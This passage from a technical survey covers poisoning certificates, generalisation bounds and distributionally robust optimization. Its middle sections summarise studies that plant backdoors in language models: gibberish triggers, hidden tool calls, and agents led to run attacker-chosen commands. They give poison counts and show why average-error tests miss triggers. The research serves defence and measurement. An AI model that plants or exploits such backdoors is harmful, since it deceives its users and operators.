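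*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes this slack by writing the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. A binary variable for each training example records whether the adversary changes it. Each attack the solver finds gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and a relaxed version of the problem gives an upper bound. When the two bounds are equal, they give the exact worst-case damage. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate.

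This method scales poorly. All the experiments used a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training points, with an hour of computing per problem. On a set of 100 points, the solver could prove its answer optimal only for up to five wrong labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five points out of 100 and about 17 trillion ways to choose ten. The solver doesn't check them one by one, but problems of this type are NP-hard in general. The interval methods certified an accuracy of 0% in all of these experiments, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the small data sets, where each bad example has more influence.

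Both approaches also assume a fixed random seed and a fixed order of the training data. Developers who retrain with another seed need a new certificate.

### From certificates to average error

Such certificates can also support bounds on the generalisation gap, the difference between a system's average loss on new inputs and its average loss on its training data. A classical stability argument is that a new input differs from a training example only in that the system has not trained on it, so if swapping one training example never changes the loss on any input by more than s, the expected gap is at most s.

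For neural networks, s is usually impossible to work out by hand. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, compute it with Abstract Gradient Training. A certificate covers only the training set that the developers have, while the expected gap is an average over all the training sets they could have drawn. The paper therefore certifies neighbouring training sets as well. Let s_k be the certified limit on the effect of one swap in any training set that differs from the observed one in up to k examples, and let B be the largest value of s_k·exp(−βk) over all k, for some β > 0. With probability at least 1 − δ,

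expected gap ≤ B · exp(β√(n ln(1/δ)/2) + nβ²/8),

where n is the number of training examples. The discount exp(−βk) is what makes this work. Changing one training example changes the exact quantity that B bounds by a factor of at most exp(β), so its logarithm can't vary much from sample to sample. With β = 1/√n and 95% confidence, the correction factor is about 3.9 for any n.

The method needs certificates for many changes at once. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, n is 10,000, and the developers want to show that the expected gap is at most 0.05. Then B must be at most 0.013. Beyond the largest k they have certified, the only bound on s_k is 1, and the discount brings that bound below 0.013 only at k ≈ 435. They therefore need useful certificates against about 435 replaced examples, or 4.35% of the data.

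In the experiments, the bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other provable bounds. The tasks ranged from a two-dimensional toy problem to a hate-speech classifier trained on the outputs of frozen language models such as Llama-3.2-1B. The bounds loosened as networks got deeper.

The theorem assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the distribution over which it averages the loss. That assumption is false if an adversary has added some of the examples, so the theorem is not a guarantee about poisoned data, even though the certificates come from research on poisoning.

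### The 250-document study

None of these certificates is close to covering a large language model, which gets much of its training text from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of that text or a fixed number of documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (pieces of words) of training text per parameter, a standard ratio of data to model size, and for the two smaller sizes they also tried half and twice as much. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and ran every configuration with three random seeds.

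The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured its effect by comparing the output's perplexity, or how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and increased perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

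The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens in total, which is a very different share of each training set:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Two smaller experiments showed the same pattern. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. Its success depended on the number of poisoned examples it had seen, even as their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. In the other, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

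Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes, and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The experiments also left out the realistic post-training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The figure of 250 is imprecise because the researchers tried only three counts, and the threshold for this backdoor lies between 100 and 250.

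### Later tests with harder backdoors

Later work supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed depends heavily on the behaviour being implanted. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to make hidden tool calls. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and backdoors became common only from about 1,000. Near this boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed. A backdoor also stopped being hidden when the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones.

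Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an agent run a command chosen by the attacker, survives post-training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in 32 attempts.

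When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, it succeeded on only 10.5% even for the largest. The poisoned text totaled about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues, so 250 documents are not enough for every attack. Because all three models were trained on the same amount of text, the study can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the training data, but it suggests that larger models are easier to poison.

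### Counts and fractions

If an attack takes a fixed number of documents m, a guarantee that the model contains no such backdoor has a breakdown share of at most m/N, which shrinks towards zero as the number of training documents N grows. Proving that at most 0.001% of training tokens are bad can therefore rule out the attack on a small model but not on a larger one trained on more data. For the 600-million-parameter model, that limit allows about 70 documents of average length, fewer than the 100 that failed to install the backdoor. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it allows about 1,550, six times as many as were enough to install it.

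The error floors for a corrupted share ε do not have this problem, and the filter example from the discussion of those floors suggests why. In that example, the clean messages of the disputed type were evidence against the adversary, so he had to match their number. When a trigger phrase never occurs in clean text, there is no such evidence against it, and adding more clean text doesn't create any. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution of the poisoned ones.

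A fraction is still the better unit when an attacker controls a source that grows with the data set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining data set. That share is roughly 1,700 times the one that was enough to poison the largest model. Developers can cover both cases by stating the limit on bad data from each source as both a count and a fraction.

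### Backdoors under a true bound

A bound on average error can also hold for a model with a backdoor. Suppose a model fails on 2% of clean inputs and always fails when a trigger is present, and the trigger occurs in one clean input in a billion. The backdoor raises the failure rate by at most a ten-millionth of a percentage point, so the 5% guarantee still holds. A test on 10,000 clean inputs has about one chance in 100,000 of containing the trigger, so it will almost certainly miss the backdoor.

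Hu and colleagues' experiments show the same thing. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples. At the largest size, they averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a model trained without poison.

The file-path trigger can occur naturally on the computers of one targeted company. If such paths appear in 0.01% of all requests, the backdoor adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate, but people at that company could trigger it every day. A guarantee about the average over all users doesn't protect them, so they would need a separate guarantee for their own inputs.

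A pointwise certificate covers inputs that contain a backdoor trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that partition and vote protects against backdoors as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. The developers don't need to know the trigger, because they can count the votes on each input as it arrives, including any trigger. If the margin is large enough, the answer is the one that clean models would have given.

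For language models, the obstacle is how little data each model gets. Certifying a prediction against 250 inserted documents requires splitting the training data into at least 500 parts, even if all the models agree. Splitting 260 billion tokens into 500 parts leaves 520 million tokens for each model. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with 26 million parameters, while the full dataset suits one with 13 billion.

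Splitting only the fine-tuning data takes less compute. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the certificates to generated text by having the models vote on each token. In its tests, an attacker who manipulated 10% of the preference data, which record which of two answers people prefer, succeeded in 9% to 47% of cases against a single model and in 0% to 3% against a vote of 20 models. A tenth of the data would normally reach all 20 parts, so these results are evidence about one known attack and do not certify robustness to others. The vote also protects only the stage of training whose data the developers split, so if all 20 models start from the same pretrained model, they all inherit any backdoor it contains.

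## Contamination neighbourhoods compared with divergence and transport balls

The inputs a system receives can differ from the clean source P in ways other than contamination. For example, every message might get a little longer, or a known kind of request might become more common. Guarantees against such changes usually cover a different set of distributions from Huber's, and a system can have a strong guarantee of one kind and none of the other.

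### The worst case over a set

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) chooses a system's parameters θ to minimise the worst average loss over a set B of distributions around a reference P:

min over θ of [ sup over Q in B of E_Q ℓ(θ, X) ],

where ℓ(θ, X) is the loss on input X. Here Q can be any member of B, not just a Huber mixture. The developers choose θ first, and an adversary who knows their choice then picks the worst Q. If the system is already finished, only the adversary's step remains, and its result is a guarantee for every distribution in B. The earlier bound on the failure rate in use, (1 − ε)R + ε, is a guarantee of this kind, with the contamination neighbourhood as B.

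According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Huber coined the term "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that cope with outliers. Early work on DRO often let B contain every distribution with roughly the right mean and variance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* objects that such a set includes distributions far from P, no matter how tight the limits on mean and variance are. For example, a variable that equals −1 or 1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard normal distribution.

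Most later work uses a ball, which contains all distributions within some radius of P. If P and Q have densities p(x) and q(x), the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of log(q/p) under Q, and the chi-squared divergence is the average of (q/p − 1)² under P (some authors halve it). The order-1 Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn P into Q. The order-2 version minimises the average squared distance and takes the square root.

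| Set around P | Inputs that never occur under P | A normal P shifted slightly | Every point of a finite sample moved slightly | Loss needed for a finite worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination neighbourhood | up to a share ε | no | no | has a maximum |
| Total variation ball | up to a share ε | yes | no | has a maximum |
| Kullback-Leibler ball | none | yes | no | upper tail at least as thin as an exponential |
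| Chi-squared ball | none | yes | no | finite variance |
| Wasserstein ball, order 1 | yes, at a cost | yes | yes | grows at most linearly with distance |

With a Kullback-Leibler or chi-squared budget, an adversary can only reweight inputs that P already produces. If Q puts any probability where P has none, the ratio q/p is infinite there and so is the divergence. When the reference is a finite sample, the ball therefore contains only reweighted versions of the observed points. A continuous clean source lies outside a Kullback-Leibler ball of any radius around its own sample, but a Wasserstein ball of moderate radius can contain it.

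The last row needs its condition on the loss because an attacker with a Wasserstein budget of ρ can move a share ρ/M of the inputs a distance M. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, this adds about (ρ/M) × M² = ρM to the average, which has no limit as M grows. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, prove the same for losses that grow faster than linearly and call the result folklore. If moving an input by one unit changes the loss by at most L, the attacker adds at most Lρ to the average.

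### Shifts that are not mixtures

Suppose P is a standard normal distribution and Q is the same distribution shifted up by 0.1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.1²/2 = 0.005, the chi-squared divergence is about 0.010, the total variation distance is about 0.04, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. Q is close to P by all these measures.

Yet no contamination neighbourhood with ε below 1 contains Q. A mixture must keep at least 1 − ε times P's density everywhere. The density of Q is exp(0.1x − 0.005) times that of P, and this factor approaches zero far to the left. At ε = 5% the condition already fails for every x below −0.46, which is where about a third of clean inputs lie. (For a Laplace distribution the factor never falls below exp(−0.1), so the same shift is a mixture with ε of about 9.5%.)

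Conversely, take a mixture that puts 99% of its probability on a normal distribution and 1% on a single distant point. Its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the normal distribution is infinite, because a normal distribution gives any single point probability zero. Its Wasserstein distance is finite but grows as the point moves away. Moving a share ε of the probability a distance M adds εM, so moving 1% a distance of 1,000 adds 10. *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld, 2023) is motivated by this weakness. However small ε is, the Wasserstein distance grows without bound as the outliers move away.

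A Wasserstein ball of radius 10 would contain that mixture, but it would also contain every distribution in which all inputs have moved by 10. If no two possible inputs are more than D apart, a Wasserstein ball of radius εD contains the whole contamination neighbourhood, but it is usually far too large to give a useful bound. Replacing the contamination neighbourhood with the total variation ball that contains it loosens the bound much less. A total variation ball of radius √(r/2) also contains the whole Kullback-Leibler ball of radius r, so r = 0.005 gives a radius of 0.05.

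### What each set does to a failure rate

In the running example, an adversary with a Kullback-Leibler budget r raises the clean failure rate R most cheaply by giving all failures one higher weight and all passes one lower weight. The worst rate q therefore satisfies

q log(q/R) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − R)) = r.

For R = 2% and r = 0.005, the solution is about 3.55%. For a chi-squared ball of radius r, the worst rate is R + √(rR(1 − R)). Each radius in the table is just large enough for the ball to contain the normal shift of 0.1. The table also lists the radius at which the 5% guarantee breaks down.

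| Set | Radius that contains the shift | Worst rate from 2% | Worst rate from 0% | Breakdown radius for the 5% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.005 | 3.55% | 0% | 0.016 |
| Chi-squared | 0.010 | 3.4% | 0% | 0.046 |
| Total variation | 0.040 | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.030 |
| Contamination | none below 1 | – | – | 0.031 |

The Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared balls give tighter bounds because they exclude more distributions. If the failure rate under P is zero, the worst-case rate over either ball is also zero at any radius, because the ball contains only reweightings of P, which cannot give probability to events that never happen under P. Under ε-contamination, the worst-case rate is ε. A perfect score under a divergence ball is therefore not reliable evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

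Developers cannot observe that the true failure rate is zero. With no failures in 10,000 clean tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is 0.03%. A Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.005 raises the limit to about 0.33%, whereas 1% contamination raises it to 1.03%.

Bounding the failure rate over a Wasserstein ball requires knowing how far each passing input is from the nearest failing input, which a count of failures does not show. The worst-case shift moves the closest passing inputs first. If 3% of all inputs pass but lie within 0.1 of a failure, a radius of 0.003 is enough to raise the failure rate from 2% to 5%. If every passing input is at least a distance m from a failure, the failure rate in use is at most R + ρ/m, where R is the failure rate in testing and ρ is the radius of the ball.

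### The clean sources that fit contaminated data

When the test data are contaminated, the developers know the mixture Q = (1 − ε)P + εH but not the clean source P. The possible clean sources are exactly the distributions whose density is at most 1/(1 − ε) times that of Q at every point. Any clean source must satisfy this bound because (1 − ε)P is one part of Q. Conversely, if P satisfies the bound, then (Q − (1 − ε)P)/ε is a valid distribution and can serve as H.

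Under this limit, the average loss is highest when P gives the largest losses the full weight of 1/(1 − ε) until its probability adds up to one. P then covers exactly the worst 1 − ε share of the losses, and their average is Horowitz and Manski's upper limit. In finance, this average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), or expected shortfall.

CVaR also has a formula that avoids sorting. For a worst share s, it is the smallest value over all thresholds η of

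η + (1/s) × the average of max(ℓ − η, 0).

In the sample of eleven losses from 1.0 to 1.9, two of which may be bad, s is 9/11 and the best threshold is 1.3. Four losses exceed the threshold, by 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so the average excess over all eleven is 1.8/11. Multiplying this by 11/9 gives 0.2, and adding the threshold gives 1.5, which is also the mean of the nine highest losses.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses this set to seek a model that works well for every demographic group when group membership is unrecorded, rather than to handle errors in data. If the smallest group makes up a share g of the population, every group's density ratio to the population is at most 1/g, so the average loss over the share g with the highest losses is an upper limit on every group's average loss. In Huber's terms, the smallest group is the clean source and everyone else is the contamination,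 so g = 10% means ε = 90%.

A chi-squared ball can give the same protection. With the definition used here, Zhai and colleagues set its radius at (1/g − 1)², which is 81 for g = 10%, but a ball of radius 1/g − 1, or 9, already contains every group of that size. The larger radius lets an adversary put all the weight on about 1.2% of the data, while a radius of 9 forces it to spread the weight over at least 10%.

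### Pessimism magnifies outliers

Concentrating on the examples with the highest losses is dangerous if some of them are mislabelled. Suppose 1% of the training examples are mislabelled and have the highest losses. They make up 10% of the worst tenth of the data. If 5% are mislabelled, they make up half of it.

The eleven values again show how much the two traditions differ. If 1.9 is mistyped as 190, the least-squares estimate of the centre is the ordinary mean, 18.5. To allow for two bad points, DRO evaluates each candidate centre on the nine points furthest from it, and the candidate with the smallest worst-case loss is 22.2. Robust statistics instead evaluates each candidate on the nine points closest to it, which gives 1.32. Both consider the same possible clean sources, but DRO uses the least favourable one for each candidate and robust statistics uses the most favourable.

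The 2024 survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* explains the contrast by the order of events. A shift in deployment happens after the developers have made their decision, so they minimise a maximum. Contamination of the training data happens before the decision, so they can try to undo the damage, and they minimise a minimum. The survey adds that this optimistic version of DRO reproduces many of the estimators of robust statistics.

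The optimistic choice can be used to fit a model, but it gives no upper limit on the model's loss, because the average loss over the nine most favourable points is a lower limit on the clean loss. Developers who are worried about bad data in both training and testing can fit the model optimistically, by trimming, and then certify it with the pessimistic upper limit on separate test data.

### Outliers in a recidivism data set

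Zhai and colleagues tested how much outliers harm DRO on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. They used four overlapping groups: White, Others, Male and Female. They trained a small neural network to minimise either the average loss, the CVaR or the worst-case loss over a chi-squared ball.

The two DRO methods were less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and on the worst-off group, which they were meant to help. Their accuracy fluctuated during training although their losses fell steadily, so the optimiser was working. The researchers then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss under ordinary training, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 examples. On the remaining 4,049, the DRO methods were accurate and stable.

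This cleaning removed a fifth of the data, but a high loss doesn't prove that an example is wrong. Reoffending is hard to predict, so many of the removed examples may have been correct records of unexpected outcomes. *Contextures* (2025), which discusses the same experiment, says that they were not all outliers. A second test is more convincing because the researchers introduced known errors by flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. Ordinary training then did only slightly worse, while both DRO methods did much worse.

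Their remedy, DORO, first looks for the most favourable clean source within Huber's model and then takes the worst case around that source. In each training batch, it drops the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses and computes the DRO loss on the rest. With 1,000 examples, ε = 1% and g = 10%, the CVaR version drops the ten highest losses and averages the next 99. On the original COMPAS data, DORO was more accurate and more stable than DRO without the trimming, and Zhai and colleagues also report improvements on photographs of faces and on online comments.

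DORO needs ε to be at least the true share of outliers. Setting ε too high still protects against outliers but can harm small groups. If g and ε are both 10% and the group's examples have the highest losses, DORO drops the whole group. The loss alone isn't enough to tell whether an example is an error or comes from a rare person whom the model serves badly. Li and colleagues also note that the algorithm has no proven bound on how far it ends up from the minimum that the theory describes.

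### A Wasserstein ball that ignores a few outliers

DORO allows for reweighting and outliers but not for small movements of every input. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) combines small movements with outliers. In its model, an adversary first moves the clean data by a Wasserstein distance of at most ρ and then replaces a share ε of them with arbitrary points. The learner measures distance after discarding whichever share ε of the probability reduces the distance most. The mixture with 1% of its mass at a distance of 1,000 is 10 away from P in ordinary Wasserstein distance and 0 away after the discarding.

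The learner then minimises the worst loss over all distributions within ρ by the new distance. Because the ignored share could be arbitrarily far away, the set also needs a limit on how spread out the clean data can be. Nietert and colleagues assume a variance of at most 1 in every direction. Their guarantee concerns the excess risk, which is how much worse the chosen parameters do on clean data than the best possible ones. For a loss with slope at most L at the best parameters, the excess risk is at most of order

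L(ρ + √(dε)),

where d is the number of dimensions. At ε = 1%, the second term is 0.1 for one dimension, 1 for 100 and 10 for 10,000. They prove that no method can do better in general. If the best loss depends on the data only through k linear combinations, √(dε) falls to √(kε). Thinner tails help as well. For data with tails like the normal distribution's, the term is ε√(d + log(1/ε)), which is about 0.1 instead of 1 in 100 dimensions.

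Upper limits on ρ, ε and the spread are enough for a valid bound. To match the rates above, developers need to know ρ and at least one of ε and the spread, up to constant factors.

The main experiment was a linear regression in ten dimensions with 10 to 100 data points, a movement of 0.1 and 10% outliers. The outliers had inputs eight times too large and outcomes multiplied by −64. Over 20 runs, the new method had low excess risk when the assumed ε was at least the true one, even at twice the true value. Standard Wasserstein DRO did badly, as expected, because the researchers chose a kind of outlier that makes its excess risk increase without limit as the outliers grow. The experiment supports the theory, but it used only small artificial data sets and one kind of attack.

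### Contaminated training data and a later shift

Li and colleagues argue that this approach confuses outliers already in the training data with a future shift in distribution, because it takes the worst case over a single set around the contaminated training distribution. When ρ shrinks to zero, the objective becomes a form of CVaR, which averages the worst 1 − ε share of the losses. This gives outliers in the training data more weight, although no shift remains to guard against. With squared loss and a Wasserstein distance of order below 2, the worst case is infinite for every estimate of a mean.

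The set they analyse leaves out the limit on spread, so these objections are weaker against the full method. The full method's objective subtracts from each point's loss a penalty that grows with the squared distance from a robustly estimated centre, so distant outliers count for less. The dependence on dimension is a more lasting problem.

Their own model keeps the two threats apart. The adversary replaces a share ε of a sample from P, and the system later meets some distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of P. The goal is the smallest worst-case loss in use. If ε is zero, this is ordinary Wasserstein DRO, and if ρ is zero, it is ordinary learning from corrupted data. The method works for linear models, which multiply the inputs by a list of weights w, with a convex loss whose slope is at most ζ:

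1. Replace the worst case by a formula. For these losses, the worst average loss within distance ρ equals the average loss under P plus ρζ times the size of w. The adversary's step disappears, and a penalty on large weights takes its place.
2. Give each training example a multiplier that reflects how strongly its loss reacts to the model's output. Update the weights and the multipliers in turn.
3. Each update of the weights needs an average of the inputs times their multipliers. Compute it with a version of the filter for averages in many dimensions, so that the corrupted examples can't pull it far.

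The multipliers are computed from the raw data, including the corrupted examples. This does no harm because every multiplier is bounded and a corrupted example's multiplier affects only its own term in the average, which the filter already treats as possibly corrupted.

If the clean inputs have standard deviation at most σ in every direction, the resulting worst-case loss exceeds the best possible by at most order σζ√ε times the size of the best weights. When σ, ζ and that size all equal 1 and ε = 1%, this is 0.1 before constants. The number of examples must be of order d log d/ε. Nietert and colleagues also reach √ε for linear models, but their radius has to cover the distance between the sample and the distribution it came from. In general, that distance shrinks only like n^(−1/d), so halving it in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as much data.

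The theorem is the first for this pair of threats to come with an efficient algorithm. It does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex, and the algorithm needs a value for ε. In its main form, the theorem allows only the inputs to shift, not the relation between inputs and outcomes.

### Small and large changes in conformal prediction

Prediction sets can also allow for both kinds of change. Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) use the Lévy–Prokhorov ball, in which an adversary may move every point by at most δ and a share ε of them anywhere. With δ = 0 this is the total variation ball. Hampel's 1971 neighbourhood was of this type, with a single number for both δ and ε.

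If a shift moves at most a share ε of the scores in split conformal prediction by more than δ, then outside that share a shifted score is at most the threshold t whenever its clean score was at most t − δ. Coverage after the shift is therefore at least F_P(t − δ) − ε, where F_P(t − δ) is the probability that a clean score is at most t − δ. Setting t to δ plus the clean scores' quantile at level 1 − α + ε guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α.

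For normal errors, α = 10%, ε = 2% and δ = 0.1 standard deviations, the threshold rises from 1.645 to 1.851, which makes the interval 12.5% longer. Raising δ lengthens the interval by twice the increase, however large δ already is, but the interval becomes infinite once ε reaches α.

A Wasserstein ball gives much weaker results here because it limits only the average movement, so the adversary can concentrate the changes on scores just below the threshold. Moving every score by at most 0.1 can lower the coverage of an uncorrected interval from 90% to 87.8%. Moving scores by 0.1 on average can lower it to about 65%, since that is enough to push a quarter of all scores across the threshold. A limit on each movement is the better model for errors from, say, a sensor with a known tolerance, while a limit on the average suits an adversary who can make a few large changes instead of many small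 ones.

### Matching the set to the threat

| Threat | Set that fits | What developers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown faults or attacks in a small share of inputs | contamination neighbourhood | upper limit on the share |
| Test records that someone may have altered or removed | total variation ball | upper limit on the share |
| Known kinds of input in new proportions | Kullback-Leibler or chi-squared ball, or a limit on the density ratio | how much more common a kind can become |
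| A small change in every input | Wasserstein ball | a meaningful distance and the slope of the loss |
| Small changes everywhere and a few large ones | Lévy–Prokhorov or outlier-robust Wasserstein ball | a limit for each |
| Bad training data followed by a small shift in use | separate treatment of the two stages | a limit for each and the spread of clean inputs |

Wasserstein guarantees require a meaningful distance, which is harder to define for text than for measurements. A small edit such as adding the word "not" can reverse the correct answer to a request, while a complete rewording may leave it unchanged. The value of a Wasserstein guarantee for a language system therefore depends on the distance its developers choose.

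A contamination share is also easier to check than a divergence or transport radius. An audit of 500 records can put an upper bound on the share of wrong ones, but no similar count gives a Kullback-Leibler or Wasserstein radius. For a radius, developers can only compare past periods and measure how far the inputs moved. They should also check why the radius in a published method was chosen. Li and colleagues point out that when the aim is to prevent overfitting, researchers let the radius shrink as the sample grows, often in proportion to 1/√n. A radius meant to cover a shift in deployment has to stay fixed, because more training data will not make the shift smaller.

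Replacing a contamination neighbourhood with another set does not always make a guarantee hold. In Priye and colleagues' data set, the share of out-of-scope requests rose from 6.25% to 18.18%, which was too large a change for a contamination bound. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the request distributions before and after the rise is about 0.083. If a system answers every request and was wrong on 5% of them before the change, its worst-case error rate within that divergence is about 16%, compared with 17% under contamination, and both exceed the 10% ceiling. The developers would do better to measure the error rates on in-scope and out-of-scope requests separately and average them, weighted by the new proportions. This requires no worst case over a set, provided the two kinds of request stay the same.
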